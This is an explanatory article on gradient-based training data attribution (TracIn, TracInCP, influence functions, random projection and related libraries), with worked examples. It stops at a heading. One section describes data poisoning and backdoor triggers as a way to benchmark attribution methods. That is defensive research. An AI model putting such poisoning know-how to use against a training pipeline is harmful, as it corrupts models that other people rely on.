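# Tracing predictions to training data by comparing gradients across checkpoints

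## Gradients, checkpoints and what it means for a training example to matter

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. Practitioners use it to find mislabelled examples, detect tampering with a dataset and work out where a model learned a particular behaviour. The problem goes back to the 1970s, when Cook and other statisticians studied how far one data point can shift a fitted regression line. For neural networks, one family of methods compares gradients, which training computes anyway, at several saved stages of training. The best-known of these methods are TracIn and GAS (gradient aggregated similarity). Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) introduced GAS in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's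 Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a small example of what such methods are for. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on about 20,000 patient records from more than 100 US hospitals to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of the 24 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang then removed the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left four children in the training data, three of them readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test data.

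An investigator who sees one of these errors wants to know which of the 20,000 records led to it. Reading the model's weights helped little, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the feature that marks a patient as a child. An attribution score was much more useful. For one misclassified child picked at random, each of the four training children scored as 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record. This case is easy because the model is simple and the experimenters planted the fault themselves, but the task is the same in a deep network.

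### Gradients and training steps

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The hospital classifier has roughly one per feature, and a large language model has billions. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's label, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90 per cent and about 2.3 when it is 10 per cent.

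The per-example gradient is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on that example would rise if the parameter increased slightly. Together the numbers form an arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase and is longer where the loss is steeper. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. In stochastic gradient descent, the training program draws an example at random, multiplies its gradient by a small number called the learning rate, subtracts the result from the parameters, and repeats this many thousands of times. Most programs average the gradients of a group of examples, called a minibatch, at each step. Pruthi and colleagues trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures in minibatches of 1,000 and went through the data 270 times, which makes 13,500 steps. Programs commonly save copies of the parameters during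 training, called checkpoints. Anyone with a checkpoint can later compute the gradient of any example at that point in training.

In a model with only two parameters, the loss on a test input might have the gradient (3, 4) at some checkpoint, and the loss on a training example A might have the gradient (4, 3). A test input here is any input whose prediction needs explaining, whether or not it comes from a test set. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. A training step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the parameters by (−0.04, −0.03), which lowers the loss on the test input by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. For a given learning rate, the dot product therefore indicates how much a small step on one example helps with another. An example with the gradient (−4, 3) has a dot product of zero with the test input, so a small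 step on it leaves the test loss almost unchanged. If the dot product is negative, the step raises the test loss.

Example B has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which points in the same direction as the test gradient, but their dot product is only 2.5 because B's gradient is short. Dividing each gradient by its length before multiplying removes the effect of length and gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The test gradient and A's gradient both have length 5, so A's cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, while B's is exactly 1. B therefore ranks far below A by dot product but slightly above it by cosine similarity. Examples that the model already predicts with confidence typically have short gradients, so their rank depends on which measure is used.

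Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a proponent, because it lowered the loss on the test input, and one with a negative score an opponent. The examples behind an error can appear as either, depending on the label used to compute the test loss. Koh and Liang used the true outcome of the misclassified child, and found the three readmitted children harmful and the fourth helpful. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the label that the model wrongly predicted, so the examples behind the error appear as proponents because they made that label more likely.

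### Falling loss and retraining

Saying that a training example mattered can mean that the loss on the test input fell when training used the example, or that the model would behave differently if trained without it. TracIn estimates the fall in loss, summed over the steps that used the example. The leave-one-out effect measures the change under retraining. It is the loss on the test input after training without the example, minus the loss after training on all the data.

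If a training example has a duplicate, it can reduce the test loss during training and still have a leave-one-out effect of zero. For example, a model might have a single parameter *w*, which starts at 0, and a training set with two identical copies of an example whose loss is (*w* − 1)²/2. No other example affects *w*, and the test input has the same loss as the copies. With a learning rate of 0.5, every step halves the distance between *w* and 1. The test loss starts at 0.5, drops to 0.125 after a step on the first copy, and drops to about 0.03 after a step on the second. If the copies keep taking turns, the loss approaches zero, with steps on the first copy reducing it by a total of 0.4 and steps on the second by 0.1. But if just one copy is removed and the model is retrained, the other still brings *w* to 1, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The loss stays at 0.5 only if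 both copies are removed.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude from such cases that leave-one-out is the worse measure when a dataset contains copies or near copies. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) also reports that near-duplicates can shrink the measured effect of an example even though the group as a whole shapes the output. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes deleting an example as removing only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with other examples stays in the data. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that a coherent group of examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects.

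Whether this is a defect depends on the use. If someone hopes to repair a model by deleting a single record, a leave-one-out effect of zero shows that the deletion won't help. But someone looking for the source of an error would see the same zero for each copy of a duplicated record and wrongly conclude that none of them contributed.

Tracing the loss can give identical examples different amounts of credit. In the example above, the first copy gets four times the credit of the second only because it came first. In real training runs, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, identical examples can receive TracIn scores that differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP, the practical form of TracIn, avoids this by scoring every training example at every chosen checkpoint, so copies always receive the same score. Equal scores cause a different problem. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach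 to Data Attribution* (2026) describes how, with any method that scores examples individually and then picks the highest-scoring ones, near-duplicates fill the list and adding their scores counts the same contribution several times. An example that gets credit for a fall in loss may also not have been necessary, since another example might have reduced the loss by the same amount a few steps later.

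Leave-one-out effects are hard to measure even with ample compute. Measuring them for every example in a dataset of *n* examples takes *n* + 1 training runs. A network trained twice on the same data also usually ends up with different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the minibatches are random, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one example. According to the survey, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving σ takes about four times as many runs.

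### Influence functions

An influence function is an estimate of the leave-one-out effect that needs no retraining. Koh and Liang brought the technique from robust statistics into modern machine learning. They start from the finished model and ask how its parameters would shift if one training example counted for slightly less. For a training set of *n* examples, the estimated change in the test loss on removing the example is

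(1/*n*) × (gradient of the test input) · (inverse Hessian) · (gradient of the training example),

with both gradients taken at the final parameters. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives. It describes how the average training loss curves around those parameters, steeply in some directions and gently in others. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. If a removal pushes the parameters in a direction in which the loss on everything else rises steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and the removal has little effect.

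Suppose the curvature in the two-parameter model is 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns A's gradient of (4, 3) into (4, 0.3), and its dot product with the test gradient drops from 24 to 13.2. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, multiplying by the inverse Hessian would leave the dot product at 24. In *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) accordingly classify TracIn as a method that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and uses several checkpoints.

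Leaving out the Hessian can reverse the sign of a score. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Without the Hessian, every training image of a seven appeared to help with a test image of a seven, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of two images. With the Hessian, many of the sevens were harmful. Adding checkpoints would not change the signs, because the same argument holds at each one. Here too, the plain dot product is right about the training step, since a step on any seven lowers the loss on the test seven. But leaving that seven out of training may still improve the final prediction, because training on the remaining examples produces different parameters. The argument about signs does not apply to deep networks, so the example does not show how often their dot products are misleading.

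The derivation of the influence function assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has converged to that point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights meets both conditions, and on a ten-digit version of the task Koh and Liang found that the formula closely matched actual retraining. A neural network's loss has many low points, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, and the standard remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping.

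Koh and Liang also tried the damped formula on a small convolutional network that had not converged. Among the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. However, after removing each example, they continued training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) later traced most of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining in neural networks to the starting point of the retraining, the damping, and the incomplete convergence of the original model. They argue that the formula is instead a good approximation to the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of the technique, also holds that the standard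 repairs to the Hessian move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

Influence functions are also limited because they use only the final parameters. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that they cannot separate an example's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning, the shorter training stage that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Gradients from several checkpoints retain some of this information.

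### Planted data and measures of success

Investigators rarely know which training examples are responsible for a prediction, so researchers often plant examples that are. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the model err on chosen inputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a retailer who tries to get a spam filter to reject a competitor's emails. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the content of the planted examples but not their labels, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples carry a trigger, such as one pixel set to full brightness, and the model later errs on any input to which the attacker adds the same trigger. An attack target is an input that the attack causes the model to misclassify.

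Poisoned examples are useful for attribution research because attackers have to make them influential. An attacker who controls perhaps 1 per cent of the data must change a prediction with those few examples, without knowing the random seed of the training run. Planted examples also tend to come in groups that push the prediction the same way, so, as with duplicates, removing one may leave the attack intact.

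An attribution method ranks the training examples by score, and the test is whether the planted ones rank highest. Precision is the share of planted examples among those inspected so far, and recall is the share of all planted examples found so far. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the two over the whole ranking. If the only two planted examples rank 1st and 4th, precision is 1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, and the usual calculation averages these to 0.75. An AUPRC of 1 means that every planted example ranks above every unplanted one. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of the data that is planted, which is 0.015 for 150 planted examples among 10,150.

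Some studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When planted examples are rare, AUC can make a method look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 10,000 examples are planted and a method ranks 100 clean examples above all ten. The AUC is 0.99, but the AUPRC is about 0.05, and an inspector has to read 100 clean examples before finding the first planted one.

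Researchers who have retrained models can check the scores against measured effects. A rank correlation uses only the order of the two lists. It is 1 if both put the examples in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which Deng and colleagues use for leave-one-out effects, also depends on the sizes of the numbers. A method can get the order right and the sizes wrong. For example, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, the summed influence-function estimates for a related group of examples tend to understate the group's true effect, yet these sums have a strong rank correlation with the true effects of such groups.

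## How the score is derived and computed

### Crediting each step to one example

Training takes the loss on a test input from its value under the initial parameters to its value under the final ones, through thousands of small changes. If every step uses a single training example, the change in test loss at that step belongs to that example alone. Pruthi and colleagues define the idealised influence of a training example as the sum of these changes over all the steps that used it. Write ℓ(*w*, *z*) for the loss on example *z* under parameters *w*, *z*′ for the test input, and *w*ₜ for the parameters just before step *t*. The definition is then

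TracInIdeal(*z*, *z*′) = Σ [ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*′) − ℓ(*w*ₜ₊₁, *z*′)], over all steps *t* that used *z*.

The score can be computed by hand for a model with two parameters. The model's output for an input *x* is *w*·*x*, and its loss is ½(*w*·*x* − *y*)², where *y* is the label. The training data contain a clean example A, with *x* = (1, 0) and *y* = 1, and a poisoned example P, with *x* = (0, 1) and *y* = 1. The attacker who planted P wants the model to output 1 on the test input *x* = (0.2, 1), which resembles P closely and A only slightly. To trace that output to its source, an investigator therefore computes the test loss with *y* = 1.

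Both parameters start at 0, so the model outputs 0 for every input and the test loss is 0.5. A step on P with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters to (0, 0.1). The output on the test input rises to 0.1 and the test loss falls to ½ × 0.9² = 0.405, so P gets a credit of 0.095. If the next step uses A, the parameters move to (0.1, 0.1), the test loss falls to 0.3872, and A gets a credit of 0.0178.

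The credits add up to 0.1128, which is exactly the fall in test loss over both steps. Pruthi and colleagues prove a lemma that the idealised scores of all the training examples always sum to the test loss before training minus the test loss after it. Each step uses exactly one example, so adding up the scores means adding up the changes in test loss over all steps. Each intermediate loss appears in that sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last losses remain. Pruthi and colleagues liken this to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the difference between two values of a function from its gradients along the path between them. The proof does not depend on the kind of model, the size of the steps or even the use of gradients.

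The lemma determines the total, but each example's share depends on the order of the steps. If A had come first, it would have received 0.0198 and P 0.093, with the same total and the same final parameters. The score also measures only the immediate effect of a step. A step on one example usually changes the gradients of others, and therefore later steps, but the example's score does not include this indirect effect. Pruthi and colleagues mention a closely related earlier technique by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara that follows an example's effect through the minibatches that do not contain it, but requires working with a Hessian.

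To compute the idealised score, an investigator would need the test loss before and after every training step. They would therefore have to choose the test input before training began, but suspicious outputs are usually found afterwards.

### From loss changes to dot products

TracIn replaces each change in loss with an estimate from gradients. When the parameters move a short distance, the change in test loss is approximately the dot product of the test gradient with the move. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the move at step *t* is −ηₜ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*), where ηₜ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*) is the gradient of the training example. The fall in test loss is therefore about ηₜ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*′), and summing over the steps gives the score that Pruthi and colleagues call TracIn:

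TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σ ηₜ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*′), over all steps *t* that used *z*.

This derivation needs two assumptions that the idealised score did not: the steps are small, and the optimiser is plain gradient descent.

In the two-parameter model, the gradient of the loss is (*w*·*x* − *y*)*x*. At the starting point, the gradient is (0, −1) for P and (−0.2, −1) for the test input. Their dot product is 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimated fall in test loss for a step on P is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The true fall is 0.095. The estimate is slightly high because the test loss becomes less steep as the output approaches 1. The error shrinks with the square of the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the estimate is 0.01 and the true fall is 0.00995, so the error drops from 0.005 to 0.00005. Large steps can make the estimate useless. At a rate of 2, the estimated fall would be 2, but the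 test loss would not change, because the step on P would move the test output from 0 to 2, as far above the label as it had been below.

The blog post *TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021) illustrates proponents and opponents with a photograph of a zucchini in a seatbelt. Other pictures of zucchinis are proponents of the correct label, and pictures of seatbelts are opponents. A picture labeled "sunglasses" is also a proponent because it contains a seatbelt, and training on it teaches the model not to label every such picture "seatbelt". Liu and Pruthi also applied the method to a model that parses requests to the Google Assistant. For the request "disable my alarm", the strongest opponent was "disable my timer", spoken while an alarm was active. This suggested to them that users often mix up the two words.

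Liu and Pruthi point out that the test input does not need a label, because an investigator can replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the model's prediction score. The sign of the dot product then has the opposite meaning, since training steps go against the gradient of the training loss. In the two-parameter model, the gradient of the test output is (0.2, 1) and its dot product with P's gradient is −1, but a step on P raises the output from 0 to 0.1. Users therefore need some care in identifying proponents when software lets them choose between the loss and the output.

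### Dividing the credit within a minibatch

Hammoudeh and Lowd call the assumption of single-example steps and plain stochastic gradient descent unrealistic, because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. When a step uses a minibatch, there is no obvious way to extend the idealised score to individual examples. If A and P form a minibatch of two, the average gradient moves the parameters from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.05), and the test loss falls by 0.0582. The whole step produces this fall, which can be divided between A and P in more than one way.

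The estimated fall can be divided among the examples in a minibatch because the minibatch's gradient is the average of their gradients, which makes the estimate a sum with one term for each example. For a minibatch of *b* examples, Pruthi and colleagues assign each example 1/*b* of the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient with the test gradient. A receives 0.01 and P receives 0.05, for a total of 0.06. The estimate leaves out 0.0018, of which 0.00005 comes from A's contribution alone, 0.00125 from P's alone, and 0.0005 from the product of the two. The exact fall is hard to divide because this last part belongs to neither example alone.

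This split requires that each example's loss not depend on the other examples in the minibatch. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, breaks this condition because it rescales every example using statistics of the whole minibatch. Nautival (2026) warns against using the per-example gradients from *Traceprop*, a system that records gradients during training, on models with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation, which language models commonly use, works on each example separately, so it doesn't cause this problem.

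Pruthi and colleagues tested the gradient estimate on a network with three hidden layers and about 240,000 parameters, which they trained to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST. For 100 random test images, they compared the actual change in test loss at every training step with the estimate for that step's minibatch. The Pearson correlation was 0.978, so the estimate closely tracked the direction and relative size of the changes in this network. The correlation would be the same if every estimate were too large or too small by the same factor, though such an error would not affect a ranking. The comparison also used minibatch totals, so it did not test how the estimate divides each total among the examples in the minibatch. Anyone who trains a model can repeat the check with little computation, since it needs only the loss on a few test inputs before and after some steps.

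### Checkpoints in place of steps

TracIn still requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples each step used. In practice this means replaying the whole training run for each new test input. TracInCP uses saved checkpoints instead, which Liu and Pruthi describe as a sketch of the training process. For *k* checkpoints with parameters *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the score is

TracInCP(*z*, *z*′) = Σ ηᵢ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*′), over the checkpoints *i* = 1 to *k*,

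where ηᵢ is the learning rate between checkpoint *i* − 1 and checkpoint *i*. The derivation makes two further assumptions: training visits each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next, and the learning rate stays constant in between. It also moves the gradients in time. Each visit took place at parameters that nobody saved, so the formula uses the gradients at the first checkpoint after the visit.

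For the two-parameter model, a checkpoint after one step on P and one on A has parameters (0.1, 0.1). The gradients there are already smaller because the outputs have moved towards the labels. P scores 0.079 and A scores 0.016. Their total of 0.095 is about 16 per cent below the true fall of 0.113, but P still scores about five times as high as A, which is close to the ratio of the idealised scores.

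The formula ignores the order of the visits, which Pruthi and colleagues consider in one sense an improvement on the idealised definition, since the order would be different in another run. They also interpret TracInCP as an estimate of how much the test loss would have fallen if training had visited the example at each of the chosen checkpoints. This interpretation holds whether or not training did so, and it therefore justifies scoring examples that were never in the training data. For example, a model trained only on A ends at the parameters (1, 0), where P's gradient has a dot product of 0.8 with the test gradient. P would have been a strong proponent, although it had no part in producing the model. An investigator can use such scores to find data worth adding. But a high score is evidence about the source of an output only if the example was in the training set, which the formula cannot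 establish.

### What holds when an assumption fails

If the steps are too large, the dot products may be poor estimates of the idealised scores, and their sum no longer matches the total fall in loss. The idealised scores and the lemma remain exact because neither uses gradients.

Most neural networks today are trained with something other than plain gradient descent. With momentum, each step also carries over part of the gradients of earlier minibatches, so the change in loss at a step no longer comes only from that step's examples. The Adam optimiser also divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. The lemma again holds for the losses before and after each step, and so does the first-order approximation, as long as it uses the actual move of the parameters.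 However, the plain gradient can no longer be substituted for that move.

Pruthi and colleagues note that the TracIn formula should change with the optimiser, but they expect the practical form of TracInCP to stay the same. They give no derivation for this, and they used TracInCP on a house-price model that they had trained with Adam. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution in large language models, can convert each per-example gradient into the update that Adam would make from it, given the optimiser's state at that step. The library also includes a later method that extends the trajectory-based scores to AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam.

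The assumption that training visits each example once between checkpoints fails in most applications, including several in the original paper. Pruthi and colleagues trained their image classifier for 270 epochs, or passes through the data, and took a checkpoint every 30 epochs, so training visited each picture 30 times between checkpoints. They think the assumption matters only for an approximate version of the lemma and that TracInCP is a useful measure without it. If every example has the same number of visits, the scores are too small by roughly the same factor, and only the drift of the parameters between checkpoints distorts the ranking. But if training samples some examples more often than others, TracInCP still gives a record used a hundred times the same weight as an identical record used once. An investigator who knows the counts can correct for this by weighting each example by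 its count.

When the learning rate changes during training, ηᵢ has no single correct value. This seems to have little effect on rankings. The learning rate for the same image classifier fell by a factor of 1,000 during training, yet Pruthi and colleagues got similar results in a search for mislabelled pictures when they weighted every checkpoint equally. They take this as support for leaving the learning rate out of the computation.

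According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), using gradients from selected checkpoints instead of every training step may reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on which checkpoints the investigator picks.

### The cost of scoring a dataset

The compute needed grows with the number of training examples, checkpoints and parameters. TracInCP needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that computing the gradients of all the training data takes about as much compute as one epoch of training. Each checkpoint therefore adds roughly one epoch of compute. The image classifier trained for 270 epochs had nine checkpoints, so even with full gradients the scoring would have taken about 3 per cent of the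 training compute. A large language model may be trained on most of its data only once, and then scoring with a single checkpoint takes about as much compute as the training run. According to Choe and colleagues, one pass over a language model's training data often costs more than a million dollars.

An investigator can compute each training gradient, take its dot product with the test gradient, and then discard the training gradient. This needs almost no storage, but the investigator must recompute every training gradient for the next test input. Storing the full gradients avoids this but takes much more space. For the small digit network, with 240,000 parameters, the gradients of 60,000 training images take up about 58 gigabytes per checkpoint at four bytes per number. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of a single example takes up 32 gigabytes, and a million examples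 would need 32 petabytes.

Pruthi and colleagues often use only the gradients of the last layer, including for the image classifier and for a text classifier with 560,000 training examples. This reduces computation but discards the information in the other layers' gradients, and for text the choice of layer affects the results.

### The rank-one shortcut

In many layers, the dot product does not require the full gradient. A fully connected layer multiplies its input *x*, a list of *n* numbers, by a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns to produce *m* outputs. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is then a table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is *gᵢxⱼ*. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix, because the two short lists *g* and *x* determine all of it. For two examples, the dot product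 of the full tables simplifies to

(*g* · *g*′) × (*x* · *x*′).

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. One example has *x* = (1, 2) and *g* = (3, 1), so its gradient table has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Another has *x*′ = (2, 1) and *g*′ = (1, −1), so its rows are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding the products gives 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8. The shortcut also gives (3 − 1) × (2 + 2) = 8. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shortcut takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million, with no loss of accuracy.

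The shortcut also helps explain why an example scores high. The factor *x* · *x*′ compares the layer's inputs for the two examples. The factor *g* · *g*′ compares how the layer's outputs would have to change to reduce the loss on each. An example scores high when the two are similar in both respects. The two-parameter model is a layer of this kind with a single output. At the starting point, P and the test input both have an output gradient of −1 and the dot product of their inputs is 1, so the score is 1 before multiplying by the learning rate. A has the same output gradient, but the dot product of its input with the test input is only 0.2.

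Language models apply each layer at every position of a text, and the layer's gradient is the sum of one rank-one table per position. Computing the dot product of two texts' gradients from the short lists that define these tables requires comparing every position in one text with every position in the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. The alternative is to build the full tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a formula from Liu, Zhou and colleagues implies that the short lists take less storage for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. But when an investigator compares large batches of texts, each full table is built once and reused in many comparisons, so the full tables take less computation for texts of about 45 tokens or more. The dattri-LLM library estimates the resources each method needs for each layer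 and operation, and uses the one that needs less. Both methods compute the same dot product, so the choice does not add any approximation.

### Random projection

Random projection shortens the gradients but adds some noise. The method multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix *G*, which has *d* rows and *p* columns, where *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is much smaller. Each entry of *G* is a random number with mean zero and variance 1/*d*. The result, called a sketch, has *d* numbers. The dot product of two sketches equals the dot product of the original gradients on average over random draws of *G*, and a larger *d* reduces the variation around that average. Pruthi and colleagues compute the sketches of the training gradients once and reuse them for every test input.

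When two gradients are almost at right angles, the standard deviation of the projection error is about 1/√*d* times the product of their lengths. With *d* = 4,096 and gradients of length 1, that is about 0.016, which would rarely disturb a strong match but could easily reorder examples with scores close to zero. Guarantees that cover every pair in a dataset are much weaker. Nautival calculates that for 100,000 examples and *d* = 4,096, the error stays within about 0.21 for all pairs with high probability. Identical directions score 1 on this scale, so a bound of 0.21 is too loose to guarantee the order of most examples. The practical case for projection therefore depends on the typical error and on experiments.

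Projection also simplifies the search for influential examples. An investigator can join each training example's sketches from all the checkpoints into one long list, do the same for the test input, and multiply each sketch on one side by its checkpoint's learning rate. The dot product of two such lists gives the whole TracInCP score, so standard software for nearest-neighbour search can find the highest scores without going through every example. For a classifier trained on the 1.28 million pictures of ImageNet, Pruthi and colleagues projected the last layer's gradients to 1,472 numbers. Storing one such list per picture takes about 7.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single machine.

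The random table is itself a problem in large models, because Choe and colleagues calculate that it would occupy 128 terabytes for 8 billion parameters and sketches of about 4,000 numbers. The rank-one structure also solves this problem. Pruthi and colleagues describe how to project the two short lists *g* and *x* separately, each to √*d* numbers, and then multiply the results into a table with *d* entries. The average is still correct, and the full gradient is never formed. The options compare as follows for a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and *d* = 1,024.

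| What is stored for each example | Numbers stored | Approximate multiplications to produce it | Dot products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | exact |
| The two short lists | 2,000 | none beyond the training pass | exact |
| Sketch from one large random table | 1,024 | 1 billion | approximate |
| Sketch from two small random tables | 1,024 | 65,000 | approximate |

LoGRA, a projection method for language models by Choe and colleagues, builds on the same construction. It projects the layer inputs and output gradients at each position before combining them. With the same model and sketch size as before, the random tables shrink from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte. *GraSS* (2025) compares how much computation such methods need. For *p* parameters and sketches of size *d*, a fast structured projection takes on the order of (*p* + *d*) log *p* operations per example,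 while LoGRA takes about √(*pd*). For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is hundreds of billions of operations versus about 6 million, ignoring constant factors. *GraSS* itself reduces the computation further by exploiting the many entries of a per-example gradient that are zero or nearly zero.

LoGRA is a method for influence functions, but its projection and storage also work for TracIn. On a language model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of a billion tokens, Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC, an earlier influence-function method that uses full gradients, and a fivefold reduction in GPU memory use. For a million examples, sketches of 4,096 numbers take up about 16 gigabytes, while full gradients would take up 32 petabytes.

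Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, identify storing and loading the projected gradients as one of the two remaining bottlenecks for large training sets, and find that reading them from disk takes most of the time for each query. TracInCP multiplies the amount of this data by the number of checkpoints.

### Recording gradients during training

Training already computes a gradient for every example and then discards it, so saving a sketch of each gradient during training avoids a separate pass over the data. Nautival's Traceprop does this by capturing the inputs and output gradients of selected layers during the backward pass, projecting them with two small random matrices, and saving the result.

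Nautival measured the extra training time on Pythia, a family of open language models, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only small added tables of weights. On the model with 1 billion parameters, Traceprop added 2.6 per cent to the training time. LogIX, the software that accompanies LoGRA, added 10.7 per cent in its fastest configuration and 148 per cent in its default one, which needs an additional pass over the data. On the model with 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop added 11.3 per cent and LogIX added 27.0 per cent in its fastest configuration. Statistics for an approximate Hessian accounted for most of Traceprop's 2.6 per cent. Recording only the gradients, which is enough for a plain dot product, added about 0.9 per cent.

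These are the developer's own measurements, and they cover only short runs with LoRA, where the layers to record are small. Nautival also cautions against reading the rise from 2.6 to 11.3 per cent as a trend, because the larger model used a different number format, and does not identify the cause of the increase. Still, the measurements are a strong reason for anyone who expects to need attribution later to record gradients during fine-tuning instead of recomputing them.

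TracIn's score pairs the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the test input at the same parameters, so recording the training gradients is not enough. If the test input arrives after training, its gradient at step *t* can be computed only if the parameters from step *t* were saved. Traceprop answers later queries without replaying the run, so it compares gradients from different points in training, which TracIn's derivation does not cover. In a single paired run, Nautival found that the recorded gradients worked as well as gradients recomputed from the final model, but did not test the difference for statistical significance. Saving a few checkpoints along with the sketches would make it possible to compute the original TracIn score.

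### Software

Pruthi and colleagues published code with their paper, and general-purpose libraries now include the method. In dattri, a library from Deng and colleagues, the user supplies the model, checkpoints, loss function and output to explain, then picks an attribution method. Switching from TracInCP to an influence function means changing one component. The library also includes single-checkpoint versions called Grad-Dot (plain dot product) and Grad-Cos (cosine similarity), and it provides functions for random projection.

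The newer dattri-LLM library is for models too large for a single graphics processor. Liu and colleagues designed it to collect gradients without changes to an existing training loop. The user puts the call that starts training in a short wrapper, and the library can save the gradients for later queries. TracIn is one of its built-in methods.

Liu and colleagues timed the library on Qwen language models with 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs and texts of 512 tokens. For Grad-Dot, the library was 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as Kronfluence and 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson, two other libraries. Averaged over Grad-Dot and two influence-function methods, it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor in each configuration. It was also the only library in the comparison to complete all three methods on the 110-billion-parameter model. These results show that the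 computation fits on the hardware, but each run scored only 512 training texts at one checkpoint. Scoring an entire pretraining dataset at several checkpoints would take far more computation.

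## What using several checkpoints adds

Suppose the attacker plants eleven copies of P in the two-parameter model's training data, and training goes through the data twice at a learning rate of 0.1. The 2 steps on A and 22 on P bring the parameters to about (0.2, 0.9). The model now outputs 0.94 on the test input, close to the attacker's target of 1, and 0.9 of this comes from the parameter that only P adjusts. An investigator with checkpoints from the start and end of training gets the following dot products.

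| Parameters | Gradient of A | Gradient of P | Gradient of test input | A · test | P · test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.2, −1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.8, 0) | (0, −0.1) | (−0.012, −0.06) | 0.0096 | 0.006 |
| Sum | | | | 0.2096 | 1.006 |

The late checkpoint ranks the clean example, A, first because the model has nearly learned P by then, and P's gradient is only a tenth of its original length. This ranking is correct for the next training step, since another step on A would lower the test loss more than another step on P. But the investigator wants to know which past steps produced the output. Adding the scores from the two checkpoints ranks P first again.

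Almost all of the sum comes from the early checkpoint, which alone would have given the right ranking. But in a real network, the investigator doesn't know in advance which checkpoint is informative about a particular test input, and using several reduces the chance of missing it.

### Fading gradients

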